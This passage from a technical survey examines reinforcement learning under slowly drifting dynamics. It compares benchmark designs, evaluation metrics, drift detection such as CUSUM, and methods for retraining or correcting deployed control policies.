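With $q=0.01$, the agent is still overconfident, because its model assumes that increases and decreases will cancel out. With $q=0.03$, the error is within the agent's estimated uncertainty. A model that included the upward trend would remove the lag, as the fitted line did.

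Forgetting has a similar effect without an explicit model of change. Before each update, the agent raises its old belief to a power $\eta$ below 1, which flattens the distribution. For the load, $\eta=0.9$ gives almost the same result as $q=0.01$.

*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes another danger of pooling data under drift. The pooled model averages several environments and may behave like none of them, and getting from one state to another can take far longer in it than in any of the real environments. The paper's remedy, confidence widening, enlarges the set of environments that the agent considers plausible.

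These corrections help only if the right environment is among the candidates. NEUBAY's models all learn from the same log, so they make similar predictions wherever the log has plenty of data. If the load suddenly becomes heavier, they may all make the same wrong prediction for a familiar push, and changing their probabilities won't correct it. A model that takes the mass as an input could still account for the heavier load, as with the worn hip.

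## What do the tests of adaptation measure?

Researchers rarely test methods for handling drift the same way. One team changes a robot's weight after every episode, another changes gravity every 50 steps, and a third moves the agent to a new environment only once. A method can do well in any of these tests and still fail on a machine that wears out slowly.

### Choices in building a test

A test can measure adaptation only if the parameter that changes affects which action is best. Otherwise, as with the cart-pole, a policy that ignores the change does as well as one that tracks it. A researcher can check this by comparing a blind policy with an oracle.

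Whether a change is slow depends on how large each step is relative to the range of values in the log. In the load example, the mass rises by 0.01 per episode, which is 2% of the range. In Ant-Weight, one of the COSPA tasks, the torso's mass is 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times its normal value in successive episodes and then drops back to 0.5. These changes are predictable but not slow, because each increase is 25% of the range and the drop spans all of it.

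The size of the steps determines how much a forecast can help. An agent that reuses its estimate from the last episode is off by 0.01 in the load example, but by at least 0.5 on Ant-Weight. This agent is hard to beat under slow drift, so a test of slow drift should include it as a baseline. Ackermann and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

The rule by which the environment changes also determines whether conditions leave the range covered by the training data. Conditions that cycle return to earlier values, but wear in one direction eventually passes the last value in the log, even if it is slow.

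Tests also differ in which policy gathers the data and which supplies the context during the test. COSPA's tests make the easier choice for both by using a single policy that ignores the hidden parameter. DORA's tests use specialist policies to gather the data and the learned policy to supply its own context, so the two methods' results aren't comparable even when both involve a robot's mass.

Finally, the observations must not reveal the parameter directly, so Ackermann and colleagues hid the torso's height when leg length varied. Including the last few readings in an observation is also a problem, because they give the "blind" policy some context.

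### What "non-stationary" can mean

*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts eleven earlier formulations of changing environments by what changes, how it changes and what information the agent has about the change. They range from a single change to a change at every step. Some researchers use "non-stationary" even more loosely.

*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduced QTPT, a transformer that learns Q-values from logged histories and adapts through its context. In one test, the agent chooses among ten actions for 200 rounds, and a hidden vector of five numbers determines the average rewards. During training, each number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the "non-stationary" test, Lin and colleagues drew the numbers from a bell curve, rescaled them to the same range, and kept the vector fixed for the whole run.

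QTPT did better in this test than in the ordinary one, which Lin and colleagues present as evidence that it adapts to changing dynamics. But nothing changed while the agent was acting. The test may also have been easier, because the rescaled numbers cluster around 0.5 with about half the original spread. An agent that assumed 0.5 for every number would therefore start closer to the true values than in the ordinary test.

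The next table compares this test with the main tests of four other projects.

| | COSPA | DORA | FORL | ODRL | QTPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Goal, wind, mass or leg length | Gravity, damping or torso mass | Sensor offset | Friction, gravity, joints, part sizes or maze layout | Hidden reward vector |
| When | After every episode | Every 50 steps | After every episode | Once, between the old and new data | Never during a run |
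| Rule | Cycle of two or five values | Random draw | Real time series | Fixed gap | Draw from a new distribution |
| Beyond the training range? | No | By up to 20% | Yes, because the training data has no offsets | No, because the log includes some data from the new conditions | No |
| Who gathered the data | One policy that ignores the parameter | A different agent in each environment | Policies with accurate sensors | Separate policies for the old and new conditions | A random policy or a bandit algorithm |
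| Evidence during the test | Earlier episodes run by the behaviour policy | The agent's own last eight states and actions | The agent's own movements and the true past offsets | Usually only the current state | The agent's own actions and rewards |
| Slow drift? | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |

Using the past to predict the next episode helps an agent only in COSPA's and FORL's tests. In DORA's test, each new value is independent of the last, so even the best forecast from past values would not help. COSPA's changes come in order, but in large, repeating steps. The real-world series in FORL's test are less regular than a cycle, but they can change sharply, and they affect only the sensors. None of the five tests has small steps that keep going in one direction.

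Existing benchmarks don't fill this gap. Lyu and colleagues compared ODRL with seven other benchmarks. One of them, CARL, changes conditions between episodes but has no offline datasets.

### How NS-Gym controls the change

NS-Gym is a toolkit that makes tasks in Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated tasks, change over time. Users choose a scheduler to set when a parameter changes, for example at every step, at regular intervals or at random times. They separately choose an update function to set how it changes, for example by a fixed amount or by a random walk. In one example, the mass of a cart-pole's pole increases by 0.1 at every step, while gravity follows a random walk and changes every three steps.

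Users also choose how much the agent is told about the change. The lowest level of notification gives it only a flag that a parameter has changed, and the next level adds the size of the change. An agent that plans ahead can also receive a model of the environment. With detailed notification, this model matches present conditions but doesn't include future changes. Without detailed notification, the agent plans with a model of the original environment.

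This lets us measure the value of knowing the present conditions. The table shows average rewards from tests in which a parameter kept changing. In the cart-pole task, the parameter was the pole's mass, and in the other two tasks it was the chance that the agent moves in its intended direction.

| Task | Agent | With notification | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Monte Carlo tree search | 702.7 | 149.0 |
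| Cart-pole | Double DQN | 100.8 | 96.0 |
| Frozen lake | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Bridge | AlphaZero | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Tree search plans by simulating possible futures, so it can use an updated model immediately. Double DQN uses a Q-function that it learned before the change, and notification hardly helps it. An offline policy would have the same difficulty unless it had learned what to do under different conditions. Keplinger and colleagues conclude that notification generally helps, but the last two rows show that it doesn't always.

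Agents in the NS-Gym benchmark train or plan in an unchanging copy of the task and encounter changes only during the test. To study data collected during drift, a researcher would have to run a policy in NS-Gym's changing environment and record its interactions.

### Average return, recovery and regret

Average return can hide whether an agent adapted. Suppose conditions change after 50 of 100 steps, and an oracle earns 1 per step throughout.

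| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step before the change | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Reward per step in the next 20 steps | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Reward per step in the last 30 steps | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total reward | 70 | 70 |
| Total reward after the change | 20 | 30 |
| Steps needed to reach 75% of the oracle's reward | Never | 20 |
| Dynamic regret | 30 | 30 |

An agent that never adapts can earn the same total reward as one that does. Run and Ding therefore recommend reporting the whole reward curve, along with the return after the change and the recovery time. Recovery time is the number of steps until the agent's return is close to the oracle's.

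Dynamic regret also doesn't distinguish the two agents here, because it adds up losses from before and after the change. Its advantage is that it accounts for changes in task difficulty. If the oracle's reward had also fallen to 0.4, agent A would have had no regret, and its lower reward would not have been a failure to adapt.

Calculating dynamic regret requires the best policy for every condition, which is usually unknown. As a substitute, NS-Gym takes several policies suited to the original environment, runs them before and after the change, and averages the difference in return. Keplinger and colleagues call this "ensemble regret", but it measures how much the change harms policies that don't adapt, so it is useful for choosing a test but not for scoring an agent.

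Recovery time suits jumps better than slow drift, because slow drift has no single moment from which to start counting. The lag is more informative under steady drift. In the load example, the mean of the last six estimates lags by 3.5 episodes.

Run and Ding also explain how to fairly compare contexts with and without outdated evidence. The two contexts should otherwise match, and the outdated evidence should come from behaviour that used to work well, because an agent can easily ignore bad examples. A third context with no evidence shows how much the agent relies on context.

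### Tracking the parameter

Return also doesn't show whether an agent has inferred the current conditions. A researcher can test this directly by using a simple model to predict the true parameter from the latent, as Feng and colleagues did with the wind.

Zhang and colleagues plotted DORA's latent and the true parameter during parts of two episodes, one with changing gravity and one with changing joint damping. DORA's latent followed almost every change, while offline ESCP's barely responded. Yet offline ESCP earned 91% of DORA's score when gravity changed and 88% when damping changed. A policy can apparently do fairly well on these tasks without tracking the parameter. Testing a blind policy would show how well, but the main results include neither a blind policy nor an oracle.

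Accurate tracking isn't enough for a good return either. The policy may not have learned to use the information, or it may perform badly when the information is slightly wrong, as in Ackermann and colleagues' test with a partly wrong oracle. A test should therefore report both tracking and return.

### How much of the oracle's advantage does a method capture?

A tempting way to summarise a result is to place it between the blind policy and the oracle:

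$$\text{share of the gap closed}=\frac{J_{\text{method}}-J_{\text{blind}}}{J_{\text{oracle}}-J_{\text{blind}}}$$

where $J$ is the average return. A method that does no better than the blind policy gets 0%, and one that matches the oracle gets 100%. On 2D-Goal, COSPA gained 15.95 points over the blind policy out of a possible 20.86, or 76%. The same calculation for all six tasks gives:

| Task | Oracle minus blind | COSPA minus blind | Share closed |
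|---|---|---|---|
| 1D-Goal | 30.16 | 32.36 | 107% |
| 2D-Goal | 20.86 | 15.95 | 76% |
| 2D-Wind | 3.93 | 4.75 | 121% |
| Ant-Weight | −47 | 307 | −653% |
| Ant-Leg | 134 | 220 | 164% |
| Barkour-Weight | 1.52 | 0.94 | 62% |

The measure fails on Ant-Weight because the oracle scored slightly lower than the blind policy, which makes the denominator negative and reverses the ranking. COSPA had the highest return on this task but gets −653%, while BOReL−, which did worse than the blind policy, gets +340%.

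An oracle given the true parameter may still learn a poor policy from the log, so its score isn't an upper bound. The gap between the oracle and the blind policy may also be mostly noise. On Ant-Weight and Ant-Leg, the gap is smaller than its margin of error, so the percentages there mean very little. Even on Barkour-Weight, where the gap is clear, the uncertainty in the blind policy's score alone could put the share anywhere from 48% to 70%. The measure is useful only when the oracle clearly beats the blind policy, and the returns should appear beside it.

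A different problem arises when an agent has to learn the parameter during the episode, because even a perfect learner can't match an oracle that knows it from the start. Lin and colleagues tested QTPT on a problem small enough to calculate the best possible result, in which the agent had ten pulls on five slot machines with unknown odds. Compared with always using the best machine, choosing at random lost 3.33 on average and the best possible learner lost 1.67, so even that learner would close only 50% of the gap between random choice and an oracle. Lin and colleagues therefore set 100% at the best learner's result, and QTPT scored 85% on this scale after training on a million logged pulls. The best possible result is rarely known for a robot, so a method that closes little of the oracle gap may still be learning well.

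ODRL's normalised scores measure general skill, so a robot can get a high score by running well without adapting to anything.

### An experiment that separates the causes of failure

After drift, an agent may earn a low return because it misread the past episodes, forecast the next one badly, or acted badly despite a correct forecast. Each of these errors can get worse outside the training range.

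A simulated version of the load example could separate them. A behaviour policy that varies its pushes would generate the log on several machines at different stages of wear, with masses from 1.01 to 1.50. One group of tests would use masses within this range, and another would use masses above it, up to 2.00. All the offline policies would use the same log and learning algorithm and differ only in the information they have about the mass. The scores below are invented to show how to read the results.

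| Policy | Within the training range | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained online at each mass | 100 | 100 |
| Offline, with the true mass | 92 | 75 |
| Offline, with a latent from another episode at the same mass | 88 | 66 |
| Offline, with a latent predicted from earlier episodes | 86 | 54 |
| Offline, with the last episode's latent | 85 | 64 |
| Offline, blind | 75 | 45 |

The differences between neighbouring rows, from the first to the fourth, measure the separate losses. Within the training range, offline policy learning loses 8 points, inference 4 and prediction 2. Beyond that range, the losses are 25, 9 and 12. Most of the extra loss comes from the policy, so a better encoder wouldn't help much. Beyond the training range, an operator would also do better by reusing the last latent than by using the predictor.

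Some further runs would test other explanations:

- **Order:** presenting the same masses in random order would show whether the predictor really uses the trend.
- **Context:** letting the learned policy supply its own past episodes would show whether the encoder depends on the old controller's behaviour.
- **New data:** repeating the experiment with newly recorded logs would show how much the results depend on one dataset.

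Ant-Weight suggests that the policy given the true mass might score below the one given a latent, which would make the inference loss negative. Testing a second oracle that receives the mass in a different form, such as a separate input for each small range of masses, could show whether the form of the input is the cause.

Ackermann and colleagues come closest to this design, because they evaluated the latent, the forecast and the policy separately. But they tested only within the training range, and the context came from the behaviour policy. They could also have measured how much forecasting errors reduced COSPA's performance by giving it a latent from another episode with the correct parameter, as they did for VRNN.

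Zhang and colleagues' tests avoid both limitations, but the changes in them are random jumps, which can't be forecast. Ada and colleagues tested forecasting and inference separately and then together, and their test with no offset shows how well the policy performs with accurate readings. However, the physics stayed the same throughout their tests.

None of these studies follows a hidden parameter as it drifts steadily out of the training range. NS-Gym could produce such a drift with an update function that repeatedly adds a small amount to the parameter.

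## When must a deployed agent learn again?

A hidden parameter that keeps drifting in one direction eventually leaves the range that the training data covers. A context-based policy may still identify the new conditions, but its weights are fixed, so it can only respond in ways it has already learned. Suppose the load in the running example reaches a mass of 2.5, but the log only covers masses up to 1.50. Even if the encoder estimates the mass correctly, the policy may still push with 1.5, so the load moves at a speed of 0.6. More context would not help, because the mass estimate is already correct.

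A network might extend a simple rule, such as pushing in proportion to the mass, beyond its data. It is much less likely to produce a new manoeuvre, such as rocking a stuck load to free it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that deployed agents should keep learning. They accept that adaptation through context can in principle count as continual learning, but consider it an open question whether a limited context is enough for an agent to explore and to work out which of its actions earned a reward.

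A fall in return doesn't always mean that the agent must learn again:

| Observation | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The latent doesn't follow the change | Poor inference | A better encoder or more informative context |
| The latent follows the change, but the agent does much worse than another controller could | Missing behaviour | Further learning |
| No controller does well | The machine is too weak or too worn | Repair |

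### The Rusting Pendulum

Behdin and colleagues illustrate the case for further learning with a toy problem, the Rusting Pendulum. An agent applies a torque $A_t$ to swing a rod upright and keep it there while rust builds up in the joint. The rod's angular velocity $\omega$ changes according to

$$\omega_{t+1}=(1-b_t\,\Delta t)\,\omega_t+\Delta t\,\Big(\frac{3A_t}{ml^2}+\frac{3g\,y_t}{2l}\Big)$$

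where $g$ is gravity, $l$ and $m$ are the rod's length and mass, $y_t$ is one of its coordinates and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. The damping $b_t$ stands for the rust and grows roughly with the square of time.

Behdin and colleagues had one agent learn throughout a run of 250,000 steps using Sarsa(λ), an online algorithm that updates its Q-values as it acts. Every 30,000 steps, they saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further updates. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the learner. On the rusting pendulum, the later copies fell behind because they had never learned the larger torques that a stiffer joint requires, while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance. The same trend appeared across 30 runs, though the researchers note that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

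However, the frozen copies were blind policies, which saw only the rod's current position and angular velocity. They could have worked out the damping if they had also remembered the previous step. For example, take a rod with $m=l=1$, $\Delta t=0.05$ and $y_t=0$. If the velocity is 4 and the torque is 2, the next velocity is 4.3 without damping and 4.2 with a damping of 0.5. An agent that remembers its last velocity and torque can calculate the damping from the new velocity of 4.2.

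A policy trained offline on pendulums with many levels of rust might therefore keep working as the damping increased, without further learning, at least until the damping went beyond the range in its training data. The experiment didn't include such a policy. Its learner also received a reward at every step and could fail without breaking anything, which many real machines can't do.

### Detecting slow drift during operation

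Tests on a log can check for a change after it has happened, but a deployed agent needs a check that runs as each new reading arrives. The simplest check raises an alarm when a single reading is far outside the normal range. It can miss slow drift for a long time because each reading still looks normal.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations instead:

$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k)$$

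Here $e_t$ is the latest error, $\nu$ is its normal average, and $k$ is a small allowance that keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. The test raises an alarm when $g_t$ passes a threshold.

Suppose an agent expects the mass to stay at 1.50, but it rises by 0.01 per episode. Each episode gives one estimate of the mass, with a random error of standard deviation 0.1. Let $e_t$ be the estimate minus 1.50, with $\nu=0$, $k=0.05$ and a threshold of 0.5. Without the noise, the sum grows as follows:

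| Episode | Error $e_t$ | Error minus allowance | Running sum $g_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

CUSUM raises the alarm in episode 15, when the mass is 1.65. A detector that reacts to any single error above 0.3 would give slightly more false alarms, about one every 740 episodes compared with one every 930 for CUSUM. The average error doesn't reach 0.3 until episode 30, but noise would probably push a single estimate above 0.3 by about episode 19.

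For a context-based policy, $e_t$ should be the prediction error that remains after the agent uses its context. A detector that tracks the mass itself would also raise alarms about changes the policy can already handle.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander with a fixed policy. The detectors learned what was normal from 30 episodes. One fault imitated gradual wear by multiplying every change in the lander's state by a factor that rose steadily from 1 over 200 steps.

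The best detector was PEDM, which uses several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, even though CUSUM had seemed well suited to this fault. Given a random step from after the fault began and another from the same part of a normal episode, PEDM scored the faulty step higher 87% of the time. Yet its alarm came after an average of 326 steps, out of a possible 334, because its threshold was the largest error it had made on separate normal data. A detector based on statistics from a rolling window raised the alarm after 81 steps but scored the faulty step higher only 80% of the time. Lowering PEDM's threshold enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps would also have flagged 49% of the normal ones.

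Averaged over all nine faults, CUSUM did no better than chance. This may be because height and speed change during a landing even when nothing is wrong. Mittag and colleagues found that the scores of six of the eight detectors, including CUSUM, tended to rise late in fault-free episodes. A separate $\nu$ for each stage of the landing might help.

Small shifts were also hard to detect. PEDM ranked only 61% of pairs correctly when changes in state suddenly became 15% larger than normal, compared with 93% when those changes became 2.2 times as large as normal. All these results come from one task and one policy, and a 200-step ramp is much faster than months of wear.

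### Adding a correction to the offline policy

Once an operator knows that the agent lacks a suitable behaviour, the most cautious update is to leave the offline policy alone and learn a correction to it. Nakhaei, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Residual Learning and Context Encoding for Adaptive Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method of this kind, ReLCE. Its action is

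$$a_t=0.75\,a_t^{\text{offline}}+0.25\,a_t^{\text{correction}}$$

A context encoder turns the last ten steps into a latent representation, which the correcting policy takes as input along with the state and the offline action. The encoder learns by predicting future states, and the correcting policy learns online with SAC.

The fixed weights limit both the harm and the benefit. If actions range from −1 to 1 and the offline policy chooses 1, the combined action can't fall below 0.5, so the correction can weaken a push that is too strong but can't reverse it.

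In the experiments, the masses and joint damping of simulated robots changed at random before every episode, by up to 25% in either direction. On the inverted pendulum, only the mass changed, to between 0.25 and 5 times its normal value. All robots except the pendulum started from medium-quality datasets. The table shows scores after 250,000 online steps, averaged over ten training runs. Adaptive BC fine-tunes the whole offline policy and uses no context.

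| Robot | Recurrent SAC, no offline policy | Adaptive BC | ReLCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 35.6 | 102.6 | 94.7 |
| Half-cheetah | 9.2 | 83.4 | 92.9 |
| Walker | 13.0 | 73.0 | 90.8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.8 | 72.7 | 100.0 |

ReLCE beat Adaptive BC on six of the ten datasets, but Adaptive BC won on all three hopper datasets. The researchers suspect that one robust policy is enough for the hopper because it can handle different masses simply by using more force. That doesn't work on the pendulum, where too much force is as bad as too little.

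In further tests on the hopper, ReLCE did better than Adaptive BC outside the training range and worse within it. It still did poorly with very heavy bodies, perhaps because the motors weren't strong enough. ReLCE also did worse at the start of fine-tuning, when the correction was still untrained. A deployed machine would perform worse in this way while working, and 250,000 steps is at least 250 hopper episodes. The experiments also drew the changes at random, so they don't show how well a correction would follow steady wear.

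### Relearning the dynamics from recent data

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents two online methods that repeatedly relearn a model of the dynamics and use it to improve the policy. R-OMBRL discards all its stored data every $H$ episodes, while SW-OMBRL keeps only the last $w$ episodes. Both give the policy a bonus for trying actions whose results are uncertain under the model.

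For a model fitted to episodes $m$ to $n-1$, they bound the error in predicting the dynamics $f_n$ of the next episode by

$$\beta\,\sigma(s,a)+\xi\sum_{s'=m}^{n-1}\lVert f_{s'+1}-f_{s'}\rVert$$

where $s'$ counts episodes. The first term is the model's own uncertainty $\sigma$, scaled by a factor $\beta$. The second is the total drift since the oldest episode in the store, scaled by $\xi$. Keeping all the data makes $\sigma$ smaller while the drift accumulates, so the model becomes overconfident, like the agent that believed the mass was constant.

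Iten and colleagues also proved that if the agent keeps $p$ episodes of data, its dynamic regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order

$$N\sqrt{\gamma_p^3/p}+\gamma_p\,p^{3/2}P_N$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $P_N$ limits the total drift and $\gamma_p$ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn. More data reduces the first term and increases the second. As with the earlier variation-budget bound, steady wear keeps the bound on the average loss from shrinking to zero.

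In simulations where the motors of a pendulum, a half-cheetah and a hopper gradually weakened, a version of the method that kept all its data accumulated far more regret than R-OMBRL and SW-OMBRL. R-OMBRL was also tested on a real radio-controlled car that had to rotate and park at a target. At full throttle, the best way to park is to slide into place. From episode 14, the maximum throttle decreased until the car had to park without sliding. After 30 episodes, R-OMBRL could park, but the version that kept all its data couldn't. A frozen policy that had learned only to slide would have had no suitable manoeuvre, however well it inferred the throttle limit.

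These methods learned online and explored on purpose, so the results are weak evidence about a policy that starts from a fixed log. Emptying the store would also discard such a log, including the parts that were still accurate. The motors' strength levelled off at a minimum, so the drift eventually slowed. Iten and colleagues treated $H$ and $w$ as settings to tune, but an operator facing unfamiliar wear would have to guess them.

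### Training on one dataset after another

An agent can also learn again without exploring if an operator keeps recording data and trains the policy on each new batch. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites weights that the agent needs for earlier conditions.

*A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas, 2025) measures forgetting using ten hours of recordings of people moving through video-game mazes. The agents learned by imitation from four datasets in turn, and the doors or obstacles usually changed from one dataset to the next. The table gives the success rate over all four mazes at the end of training, as an average over six such sequences and for one sequence of large mazes.

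| Method | What happens with each new dataset | Six sequences | One sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | The first policy stays in use | 61% | 65% |
| Fine-tuning | One policy trains on the new data | 71% | 35% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | One policy trains on the new data, with a penalty for changing important weights | 73% | 40% |
| Replay | One policy trains on all the data so far | 84% | 76% |
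| Separate copies | A copy of the policy trains on the new data | 90% | 87% |
| Progressive networks | A new network trains and reuses features from the frozen old ones | 93% | 94% |

In the last column, fine-tuning did much worse than never updating the policy. The two methods that preserved old skills best also needed more memory with every dataset.

*TSN-Affinity* (Żurek, Faber and colleagues, 2026) reduces this growth by giving each task its own subset of a transformer's weights and freezing them afterwards. After training on five Atari games in turn, a single network of this kind reached 88% of the target scores, compared with 76% for replay and 18% for plain fine-tuning. The full method, which can add copies of the network when tasks differ too much, reached 90% with four copies. On three robot-arm tasks, its best version used three copies, one per task, and was only slightly better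 than replay.

This approach is poorly suited to slow drift. The agent has to know which task it faces to select the right weights, but a machine that wears gradually has no clear boundaries between tasks. The network can also run out of free weights. Each Atari game took half of those remaining, so five games filled 97% of the network. If each month of wear counted as a new task, a single network would be nearly full after five months.

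Agents in both studies also score higher if they remember every earlier task. A robot that only wears down doesn't return to its earlier condition until someone replaces the worn part, so forgetting how to control it in that condition does no harm before then. Remembering matters much more when conditions recur, as they do with the seasons.

### The case for continued learning and its costs

Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent should never stop learning if it still receives a reliable reward and its environment is too complex for it to have found the best policy in advance. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers. It handles over 400 million requests a day and collects fresh feedback for its next update in 1.5 to 2 hours. Online learning led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Their other example, Lyft's system for matching drivers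 with riders, learns from the outcomes of its matches and raised revenue by more than $30 million a year.

These figures show that learning during deployment can help, but they don't separate the benefit of learning continually from the benefit of a better training method. Both companies have a huge amount of feedback, and a bad suggestion or match does little harm. A single worn robot has far less data and may break something while it explores.

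The argument for a fixed policy is that engineers can test it thoroughly and list its failures before anyone relies on it. Behdin and colleagues reply that these tests become outdated because the policy's performance declines as conditions change. They also accept that periodic retraining is a form of continual learning, which narrows the dispute to who decides when and how to update. They agree that their argument doesn't apply without a trustworthy reward. For example, if a worn sensor reads 10% too high, an agent that learns from its readings will learn to move too slowly.

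Fine-tuning can be unstable even when the environment stays the same. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports fine-tuning results for 63 combinations of task, dataset and offline method. When the offline policy was better than the average behaviour in its dataset, fine-tuning methods that stayed close to the policy did best in 24 of 32 cases. When the policy was worse than that average, methods that kept replaying the dataset did best in 19 of 23. In one of these cases, fine-tuning without the old data made the Q-values diverge.

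This rule could mislead an operator after drift, because the log's returns were earned under the old conditions. In the load example, a skilled operator's log looks perfect, but replaying it would train the agent to return to pushes that are now too weak.

Final performance can also hide losses during an update. If an agent's return falls from 80 to 50 during fine-tuning and then climbs to 95, it ends up 15 higher, but someone had to tolerate the poor performance in between. Ni and colleagues propose training the offline policy to be adaptable from the start, which might reduce such losses.

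Every update also produces a new policy that needs testing. According to *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), estimates from logged data are generally too unreliable to decide which policy to deploy. Its method fine-tunes one of several candidate policies in each online episode, then fits a line to that policy's recent returns to forecast its performance. It uses the forecasts to choose the next candidate, favouring those that could plausibly do best. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of selection because performance can be volatile during fine-tuning.

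Testing on the real machine takes time. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20 and a loss of 5 would matter, the old and new policies each need about 130 episodes before a difference of 5 is twice its standard error. The two policies should also take turns, as in Lyft's trials, because the machine may wear between tests. If the old policy earned 100 last month and the new one earns 95 this month, the new one looks worse, but wear might have reduced the old policy's return to 90. For the same reason, an old policy kept as a fallback needs retesting as the machine wears.

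In the load example, the mass would rise from 1.50 to 4.10 during those 260 episodes, so a policy with a fixed push would be out of date before the test ended. A policy that infers the mass from context and has already learned good pushes for masses up to 5 would still work. An operator could prepare such a policy by adding weight to the load and recording how it moves, long before wear makes the load that heavy.
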